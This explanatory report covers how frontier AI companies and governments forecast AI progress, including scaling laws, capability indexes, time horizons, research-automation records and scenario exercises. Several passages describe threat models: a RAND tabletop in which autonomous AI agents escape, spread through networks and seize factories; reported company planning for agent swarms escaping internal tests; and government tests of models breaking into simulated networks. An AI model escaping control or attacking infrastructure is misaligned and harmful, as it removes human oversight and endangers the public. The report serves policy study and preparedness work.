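# Forecasting and scenario planning inside frontier AI companies, and what governments can see

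## What AI companies know before governments do

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its staff test a new model, and often use it in their own work, before anyone outside the company can use it. They also know roughly what the company plans to train next. The governments that have to regulate these companies, or prepare a country for what they build, have less information. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not.

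In 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* described a "foresight gap" in which the British government could not see advances in AI coming and so made policy in a hurry after each launch. Public information was also shrinking. Developers had until recently published how much computing power went into their large models, but OpenAI stopped doing so with GPT-4, citing competition and safety. AI policy researchers still disagree about how wide the gap is, whether it lets companies predict AI progress better than outsiders can, and how far law could narrow it.

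### The companies and the public bodies that face them

The main American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The May 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* calls these five the "major frontier labs". Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, train models that are not far behind.

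Three public bodies deal most directly with frontier AI companies. One is the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in November 2023 within its science and technology department. It tests powerful models before release. No law requires companies to hand over their models, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on their goodwill. The institute has political support, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

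Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. These agreements are voluntary too, and when CAISI signed them Congress had not given the centre a permanent legal footing.

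The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has firmer legal authority. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and impose fines. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers report how they have used a model, including to build other models. But Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that the code does not specify what a company must disclose about the models it uses internally.

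### Forecasts and scenarios

Companies and governments both use forecasts and scenarios to think about future AI, and the two are easy to confuse. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, with a date or number attached so that somebody can check it later. A scenario is a plausible course of events, though not necessarily a likely one, that people use to test their decisions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, includes a forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute. Before December 2025, the institute asked experts about FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. They gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of its undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Anyone can compare the forecast with the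 models' actual scores in those years.

The OECD wrote four scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slowest, progress has stalled, and AI quickly does many tasks that would take a person hours but remains unreliable and needs a lot of supervision. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can pursue broad goals much as a remote employee would. The OECD judged all four plausible but did not assign them probabilities. A labour ministry could still use them, for example to check whether a retraining scheme would make sense in every one.

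### From war games to oil

Most accounts, including SRI's *Scenario planning*, credit scenario planning to Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how two groups of RAND researchers built competing versions of a "Cold War Game" in the 1950s. One group, the mathematicians, tried to reduce international politics to the payoffs of game theory. Players of their version resorted to nuclear weapons early. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a fictional Middle Eastern power then occupied both countries.

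The social scientists had people play governments in realistic detail, and nobody in their game used a nuclear weapon. W. P. Davison later recalled "a sense of crushing responsibility". Players who had called for bold policies in print turned cautious once they had to choose. The social scientists' game spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department, while the mathematicians' version failed because they could not find workable numbers for human behaviour. This compares only two games, with different rules, but it suggests that the design of an exercise can determine much of its outcome. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) made modest claims for the method: it taught the players something, let them try a strategy before it was tried in real events, and raised questions for research.

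Shell, the Anglo-Dutch oil company, brought the idea into business. In the 1960s it planned with six-year forecasts that assumed existing trends would continue. In 1967 two of its planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part in a scenario exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. Wack (1985) writes in *Scenarios* that Shell began to experiment with scenarios in 1971 because its long-range studies showed that power in the oil market was about to pass from buyers to sellers, a shift that a forecast drawn from past trends would miss.

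In September 1972, Shell's planners gave top management two families of scenarios. In one, oil supply was disrupted around 1975. In the other, there was no disruption, and the planners spelled out what that would require. One version needed three miracles: enormous finds in every oil region at once, producing countries willing to deplete their reserves to meet customers' demand, and no crisis that would ever require spare capacity. This showed managers who had been counting on business as usual how much they were assuming. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than in the planners' scenarios.

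Shell also took its warning to the governments of the main oil-importing countries and explained how the disruption would affect their inflation and balance of payments. The planners came away convinced that these governments would react only after the fact. Within Shell, Wack estimated that no more than a third of the critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. Both the governments and Shell's managers had the information, so secrecy was not what kept them from acting.

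Wack was describing his own success more than a decade later. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a historian's reading of Shell's archives, is less admiring. It reports that the company took up scenarios partly because it feared new forms of state intervention, and that its planners saw them as a way to build good relations with governments. The planners' first pair of scenarios contrasted a "Belle Epoque" of free trade and growth with a world in which governments regulated the oil industry and the big companies declined and died. Shell clearly wanted officials to prefer the first, although *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), like other management writing, insists that scenarios are not predictions or preferences. AI companies now face the same suspicion in debates about regulatory capture, the steering of regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry.

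Wack criticized scenarios that only assign different values to an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel. The OECD's scenarios for four speeds of AI progress are fairly similar, although each includes an explanation of what would cause that speed.

### Measurements, internal models and plans

What a frontier developer knows and a government does not falls into roughly three kinds.

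Measurements are the records a company gathers as it trains and sells its models. Developers know which data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how a model did on unpublished tests. After release they also hold the usage logs, which *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies as the primary source of information on how people use a system and how it behaves. Companies disclose little of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 index of openness in which major developers averaged 34% on training data, 31% on risk mitigation and 15% on the effects of their models in the world. Outsiders can't easily reproduce the measurements either, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

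An internal model is one that a company uses itself, before or instead of releasing it to the public. Bengio and colleagues state that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Charnock and colleagues use a wider definition, in which a model counts as internally deployed if it does privileged work in the company, such as AI research or generating training data for its successors, even when customers can use the same model. That makes sense for someone worried about sabotage or accidents, because the danger depends on what the model has access to. Release matters more for who knows what about a model, because until it is released, only the company and those it invites can test it. But an outsider may know a public model well and still not know how much of the company's own research it is doing, which the wider definition takes into account.

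AI companies sometimes volunteer information about how their own staff use their models. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development and reported an average fourfold productivity gain from the preview version.

Finally, a company knows its own plans, including how much computing power the next model will get, when training will start, and whether and when to release the result. Mulani and Whittlestone observed that developers know a model's computing needs in advance because they have to budget for them. Some plans are public, such as the $65 billion and $500 billion that Meta and OpenAI have announced they will spend on computing infrastructure. These totals do not show how a company will divide its computing power between paying customers and its own research, which may be more informative. Charnock and colleagues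 argue that a shift of computing power and staff toward internal use can signal how fast a company is automating AI research. They also recognize that companies hesitate to publish this information because a rival could learn of a new training run long before release, or speed up its own research in response.

Plans differ in kind from the rest because a developer partly decides the future it forecasts. Once a company hands over a test result, the regulator knows what the company knows, and the result won't change. But the company can change a plan the day after disclosing it. When executives predict a much stronger model by next summer, they may be right partly because they have ordered the chips and set the date. Shell's planners, by contrast, had to work out what Iran and Saudi Arabia would choose to do with their oil. A frontier developer is more like the Saudi oil ministry, which helped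 make those choices.

The comparison is limited because a ministry knows what will come out of its well, whereas a developer controls what goes into a model and can still misjudge what the model will be able to do. Anthropic, whose new institute for studying AI's effects also works on forecasting AI progress, says that the builders of frontier systems have information that no one else has. That is surely true of their measurements and plans, but it doesn't mean they know what the next model will be like.

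### Where the companies do not know either

Bengio and colleagues distinguish information asymmetries, where developers hold facts that others lack, from gaps in scientific understanding, where even developers cannot yet answer the question. For example, researchers cannot reliably explain why a model produced a particular output, and a model's results in tests before release are a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

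In 2025, developers tested several new models for the ability to help a novice make biological weapons, could not rule it out, and released the models with extra safeguards. A government without those test results knew less than the companies did, and the companies could have closed that gap by sharing them. But even with the results, the companies could not say whether the danger was real. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises the same problem with benchmarks in general, which often miss important capabilities, so a score is hard to translate into a level of risk.

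A law that forces disclosure can give a regulator the facts a company has, but not answers the company lacks. Disclosure would still be necessary if the science improved. Bengio and colleagues expect the information asymmetries to persist even if researchers closed every scientific gap, because companies have reasons to withhold information. They say the legitimate reasons include protecting intellectual property and security, but that secrecy can also hide questionable practices, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed material.

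### What governments know that companies do not

Governments also hold information that AI companies lack, including intelligence and other secrets that bear directly on what malicious users could do with a model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) lists undisclosed software vulnerabilities, data on dangerous pathogens and expertise in fields such as nuclear physics. Officials who combine a model with such information may find abilities that its developer could not test for. Hardly anyone can say how large this effect is, because the secrecy that creates the advantage also prevents outsiders from measuring it. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government can take part.

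Public bodies can also examine several companies at once. A developer can buy access to a rival's released models, but not to its unreleased models or to versions with the safeguards removed. Developers frequently give CAISI such models. Britain's AI Security Institute has compared the hacking abilities of freely downloadable and closed models, and found that the leading downloadable models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier.

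The institute drew on both advantages in its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported in December 2026. It had built a series of simulated computer networks in consultation with the national cyber security agency, the hardest of which had no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into that network in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The institute could also compare the results with its April tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it judged the newer models far better at finding a line of attack. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, and on simulated networks rather than a live company network with defenders watching. Even so, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could easily have made the same comparison alone.

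Governments can pass laws that require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send the state quarterly summaries. *The Closing Window* argues for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, protection for employees who speak out, and tracking of AI progress abroad. It warns that without such visibility, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

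## How developers forecast their next models

A frontier developer has to pay for its largest training runs before it can test the results, and it cannot afford to repeat them with different settings. Its researchers therefore train small models, measure them and extrapolate the results to larger ones. They also project trends from existing models, and have recently begun to measure how much of the company's research is done by AI.

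### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from the computing power, data or size used to train it. The version that depends on computing power alone is:

L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text in documents it has not seen. C is the computing power used in training. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited computing power because nobody can always guess the next word someone will write. The rest of the loss equals a when C is 1, and b sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

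Suppose a company trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and measures losses of 3.000, 2.589 and 2.262. The first tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by 0.411, and the second cut it by 0.327, about 0.8 times as much. Under the formula, every tenfold increase multiplies the removable error by the same factor, here about 0.8, so b is about 0.1. The first drop of 0.411 was therefore about a fifth of the removable error, which must have started at about 2, leaving 1 for c. The company now plans a run with 1,000,000 units, 10,000 times as many as in its largest test. Six tenfold increases from 1 unit shrink the removable error from 2 to about 0.5, so the forecast loss is about 1.5.

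If the third measurement had been 0.01 higher, the same steps would have given 1.58. Small errors grow over a long extrapolation, so a developer wants many small runs that use the same methods planned for the large one.

The best-documented success is now more than three years old. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted this formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on company code that was not in the training data.

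But a loss of 1.5 means little to a manager or a regulator, so OpenAI also tried to use models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It extrapolated the negative logarithm of each problem's pass rate, averaged over the problems, which fell as a power of computing power, much as the removable loss does.

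A made-up problem shows why the logarithm helps. Suppose the negative natural logarithm of the pass rate halves with every tenfold increase in computing power. A small model that solves the problem in 5% of attempts has a value of 3. The next three models, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, have values of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which correspond to pass rates of 22%, 47% and 69%. Someone tracking only the pass rate would see the models go from nearly useless to fairly good, while the negative logarithm halves at every step.

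OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI's report graphs only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI described its predictions for the other groups as almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The method works only for problems that even the small models solve occasionally, because developers cannot extrapolate from a pass rate of zero. This seriously limits its use for safety, because the worrying abilities are often ones that smaller models lack altogether.

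Other tasks were hard to predict because the trend changed direction. In one called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the examples in the prompt are misleading because every good bet wins and every bad one loses. The model must then judge a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. Larger models had been doing worse at this, apparently because they picked up the wrong pattern more readily. GPT-4 reversed the decline, so anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted a worse result when performance in fact improved.

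Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that whether a model picks the right option depends partly on how much probability it gives each wrong one, so a forecaster has to predict that too.

Since GPT-4, reinforcement learning has made loss a weaker guide to ability. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. GPT-4 was trained this way using human feedback, but OpenAI found that this made no significant difference to its exam results. Those came mainly from the earlier training on text, so a forecast of that stage covered most of what mattered for the exams. Reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according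 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. Two models with the same loss could now differ greatly in ability because one practised on more or better tasks.

The amount of reinforcement learning has also grown at a rate that may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis posted in early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of companies' computing power. A company that devotes 1% of its training budget to reinforcement learning can multiply that tenfold by spending 9% more overall. If the share is already half, the same tenfold increase requires a budget five and a half times as large. Anyone who knows the share can estimate how much more reinforcement learning a company can add before its total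 budget must rise sharply.

Outsiders usually do not know how much computing power a company used to train a model, what results its smaller training runs produced, or how it carried out those runs. Even in the GPT-4 report, OpenAI drew its graphs with the model's undisclosed computing power set to 1, so readers could see that the prediction had worked but could not use the curve to make their own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside in 2026. Anthropic showed it the computing power for each stage of training and forecasts of how future models would score, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary. In the published version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered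 most informative.

### Capability indexes

Forecasters can also start from benchmark scores, but models soon reach nearly full marks on each benchmark, and scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that this leaves forecasters without the data for a long trend line. A capability index avoids this problem by combining a model's results on many benchmarks of differing difficulty into a single score.

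The research group Epoch AI publishes a widely used one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It rests on a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

P is a model's predicted score on a benchmark, A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and e is about 2.718. The constant s describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Epoch starts with a large table of scores, which has many gaps because few models have been tested on every benchmark. A computer then searches for the combination of abilities and difficulties that best fits the table.

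For example, suppose s is 1. A model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. According to the formula, its ability is one point above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one point below the hard one's. If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, the model's ability is 1 and the hard benchmark's difficulty is 2. Six months later, a new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which gives it an ability of 3, even though it was not tested on the easy one. If ability keeps rising by two points every six months, the next model, six months later, will have an ability of 5 and should score about 95% on the hard benchmark.

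Near the top of the curve, though, models of different ability get similar scores. On that same benchmark, abilities of 6 and 7 would produce scores of 98.2% and 99.3%, and a few badly written questions could hide the difference. An index also leaves out whatever its benchmarks don't test, which is mostly work that is hard to score automatically. Someone also has to choose the index's scale, because the mathematics doesn't determine how much progress a point represents. The claim that a company is progressing "twice as fast" assumes that a point represents as much progress now as it did two years ago.

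Developers can do the same calculation with more data. OpenAI keeps an in-house version of the ECI, on which frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's figure is 14 points a year, but it goes back to late 2024, so the difference may come from the dates as much as from OpenAI's extra data.

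The effect of private data is clearer in Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI. Anthropic reported in its Haiku 5.5 documentation that progress on the index had sped up by a factor of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) reports that METR put the figure at 1.9 because it could include models that Anthropic had not released.

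Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling in the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. That length would double about every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, and about every 3.7 months at OpenAI's 16.4 points a year.

### Time horizons and doubling times

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task six times, fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve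 crosses 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also uses a logistic curve, but METR uses human completion time as the measure of difficulty.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes about half the time. The model itself usually works for less time than that, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Its success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it completed about a third on every attempt and failed about a third on every attempt.

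If horizons double at a steady rate, a forecast takes one line. A horizon of H₀ today becomes H₀·2^(t/d) after t months, where d is the doubling time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months. Starting from 27 hours, the two rates give very different futures:

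| Months ahead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 hours | 49 hours |
| 12 | 270 hours | 89 hours |
| 24 | 2,700 hours | 290 hours |

At the faster rate, models would by late 2028 complete tasks that take people well over a working year, compared with about seven weeks at the slower rate. There is no sign so far of the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expected, since a doubling time of 3.6 months equals the tenfold annual growth it calculated early in 2026.

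The method needs tasks that models cannot yet do, because METR uses failures as well as successes to locate the 50% point. As models improved, METR began to run out of such tasks. In January 2026 it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By its February progress report, even the larger suite was nearly saturated. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR then warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It reached the 27-hour figure later, using new and harder tasks.

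At a doubling time of 3.6 months, progress from 8.5 to 55 hours takes nearly ten months, so a forecaster who relied on that measurement could not have placed the model on the trend more precisely than that.

The trend in METR's time horizons has proved more robust than the horizons of individual models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's speed and another's would shift them by a factor of 2.3. If METR overestimated every human time by the same percentage, all the horizons would fall together and the slope would not change. The slope would be wrong if METR had hired stronger people for the harder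 tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data. METR itself estimated in March 2026 that correcting for noise in the human times could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, although it could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A 30% reduction equals only about two months of progress at the current rate.

Outsiders depend less on companies for time horizons than for scaling laws. METR chooses its own tasks and keeps some of them private, so a developer cannot rerun the whole test. But METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, and measuring it usually takes at least one or two weeks. A developer can test an internal model on similar tasks long before then and see the next point on the trend.

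### Records of AI doing AI research

All of these extrapolations assume that research will continue much as it did while the trend formed. AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems, could make that assumption false. If research speeds up, the next model will arrive sooner than past gaps between models suggest. Developers have therefore started to track this automation, and OpenAI has published the most detailed figures.

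In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how long each of its researchers' requests would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent succeeded. The company left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours of human work needed at least one human intervention.

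The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. October's agents therefore did better on the longer tasks than March's had on tasks half as long, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. On METR's trend, it would have nearly quadrupled over the same period, but these four percentages are too coarse to show whether it did.

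Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 35% of assignments to launch training runs, 29% of those to build environments for training and testing models, and 25% of those to write the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

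The spread matters for forecasting because the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If agents made half of research work ten times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only about 1.8 times faster. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. Coming up with ideas may be one of these tasks. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of those who worked on the initial training said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

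OpenAI warns that part of the rise in success may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones. If researchers give it equal numbers of each, it succeeds 40% of the time. If they learn its weaknesses and make three-quarters of their requests routine, it succeeds 50% of the time without having improved. Success rates can also understate improvement, since people who come to trust an agent may give it harder work. An outsider would need the underlying records to separate changes in the agent from changes in its tasks, and OpenAI publishes only summaries.

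These records also suggest that the benchmark trends are optimistic. An agent that succeeds at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a time horizon of perhaps two or three hours in real work, while METR's tests of public models gave horizons of up to 27 hours. Naam finds that, at 80% reliability, OpenAI's agents manage tasks of about 16 minutes and Google's manage tasks of about 9 minutes. Horizons projected from capability indexes are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He concludes that benchmark-based forecasts badly overstate what AI can do inside a company.

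Some of the difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and by some estimates they take up to ten times as long as an employee who knows the codebase. Real requests are also vaguer than test questions, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure to allow for that. A large gap remains, and he is probably right that the company's records are the better guide to how soon AI will speed up research. Benchmarks are more useful for judging whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, because a computer can check the result of an attack, as it can with a benchmark task.

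### How safety frameworks use the forecasts

Several developers have safety frameworks, policies that tie particular capabilities to particular safeguards. A safeguard such as better protection against theft takes months to build. If a company waits for a test to show that a model has one of these capabilities, the safeguard will be months late, so the company has to forecast when its models will reach that capability.

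The doubling time determines how early a company must start work on a safeguard. Suppose a framework required stronger security before any model reached a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work. The company tests its models every three months and needs six months to put the security in place. In the worst case, nine months pass between the last test below the level that triggers the work and the finished safeguard. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows 5.7 times in those nine months, so the company has to begin as soon as a test shows 28 hours. The best public models were at about that level in November 2026. With a doubling time of seven months, the company could wait until a test showed 66 hours. Because the measurements are so uncertain, a cautious company would act on the top of the estimated range.

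Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes one of Anthropic's thresholds as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR later estimated that research had sped up about two times, though possibly as little as 1.3 or as much as 3, and that not all of the speed-up was due to AI. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already reached the threshold. Because the estimate's range is so wide, a company can reasonably argue either way about whether its safeguards are due.

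On 7 August 2026, while GPT-6 Astra was still in development, preliminary evidence suggested that it might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI responded by moving work on the model into more secure research environments. Over the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.

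## Scenario exercises in companies and in government

Companies and governments use scenario exercises to rehearse the decisions they will face when a dangerous model arrives. Even a good forecast leaves open who will make each decision and how much they will know at the time. In a tabletop exercise, a common kind, participants talk through a crisis as a facilitator reveals it in stages.

### How a tabletop exercise works

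RAND, where the Cold War games began, now runs tabletop exercises on advanced AI under the name Infinite Potential. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that takes two hours and needs no preparation from the players. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025.

The organisers write the whole scenario beforehand. They set it 12 to 18 months in the future and tell players to assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today. Between 10 and 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Each speaks for an office, such as the Treasury or the State Department, without having to imitate its head. The facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting.

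In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a cyberattack that has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, argue about what the government should try to achieve, review options from their imaginary staffs, and agree on what to tell the president.

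The second turn takes place a week later in the game. The players learn that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own. The agents have spread through computer networks worldwide and are taking control of factories. The players advise the president again, then review what they recommended in the first turn. In some runs they also "backcast", working backwards from the disaster to what somebody could have done to prevent it.

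The first turn was hard because players did not know who the attacker was. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should then move to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks. The government could not do all of this at once, so players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

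Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts later compare the notes from all the runs. They list the questions on which the players' advice depended, the capabilities players wished the government had, and the plans they wished already existed. One of the capabilities was a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly. Many players pointed out that most AI talent works in the private sector, so the government might need help from AI companies, which in a real crisis could include the company whose model had escaped.

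RAND writes the second turn in advance, so the players' decisions in the first can't prevent the disaster or make it worse. The exercise can therefore show what people would want to know and where they would disagree, but it can't test whether their advice would have worked. Across the four runs, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and the other 17 were current or former US government staff. Eleven of those 17 played in the fourth run, which had no analysts.

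### Crisis planning at the companies

Much less is public about how AI companies rehearse a crisis. The main source is *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report of 9 October. According to the report, top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They expect a large cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. It might start with a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with someone misusing a model that is already available. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

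Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called that idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

The executives' planning also covers the political revolt that would follow. Their planners assume that the Democrats, stronger after the November 2026 midterm elections, would move fast to shut AI down. They also expect this to be difficult because many members of Congress know little about AI, a halt to data-centre construction could damage a fragile economy, and anyone can already download capable models that no law could recall. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reported that several AI chief executives had privately expressed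 concern about a movement to ban AI in March, before the exercises that Axios describes. It also reported a poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively.

In practice, the planning is mostly a hurried effort to educate members of Congress. Executives see no chance of new regulation passing now, but Curi reports that they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe. Like Shell's planners in the 1970s, AI executives appear to expect governments to react only after the event, and they want members of Congress to be familiar with their proposals by then.

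OpenAI confirmed to Axios that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" in which they work through a range of possible events. A spokesperson said, "These scenarios are not treated as inevitable." The statement did not mention a political revolt, and Anthropic declined to comment. The Axios report does not describe who took part in any particular exercise, what happened in the scenario, or what the company decided afterwards. The planning may range from formal tabletop exercises with turns and notetakers to conversations among executives and lobbyists.

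### The Anthropic Institute and OpenAI's chief futurist

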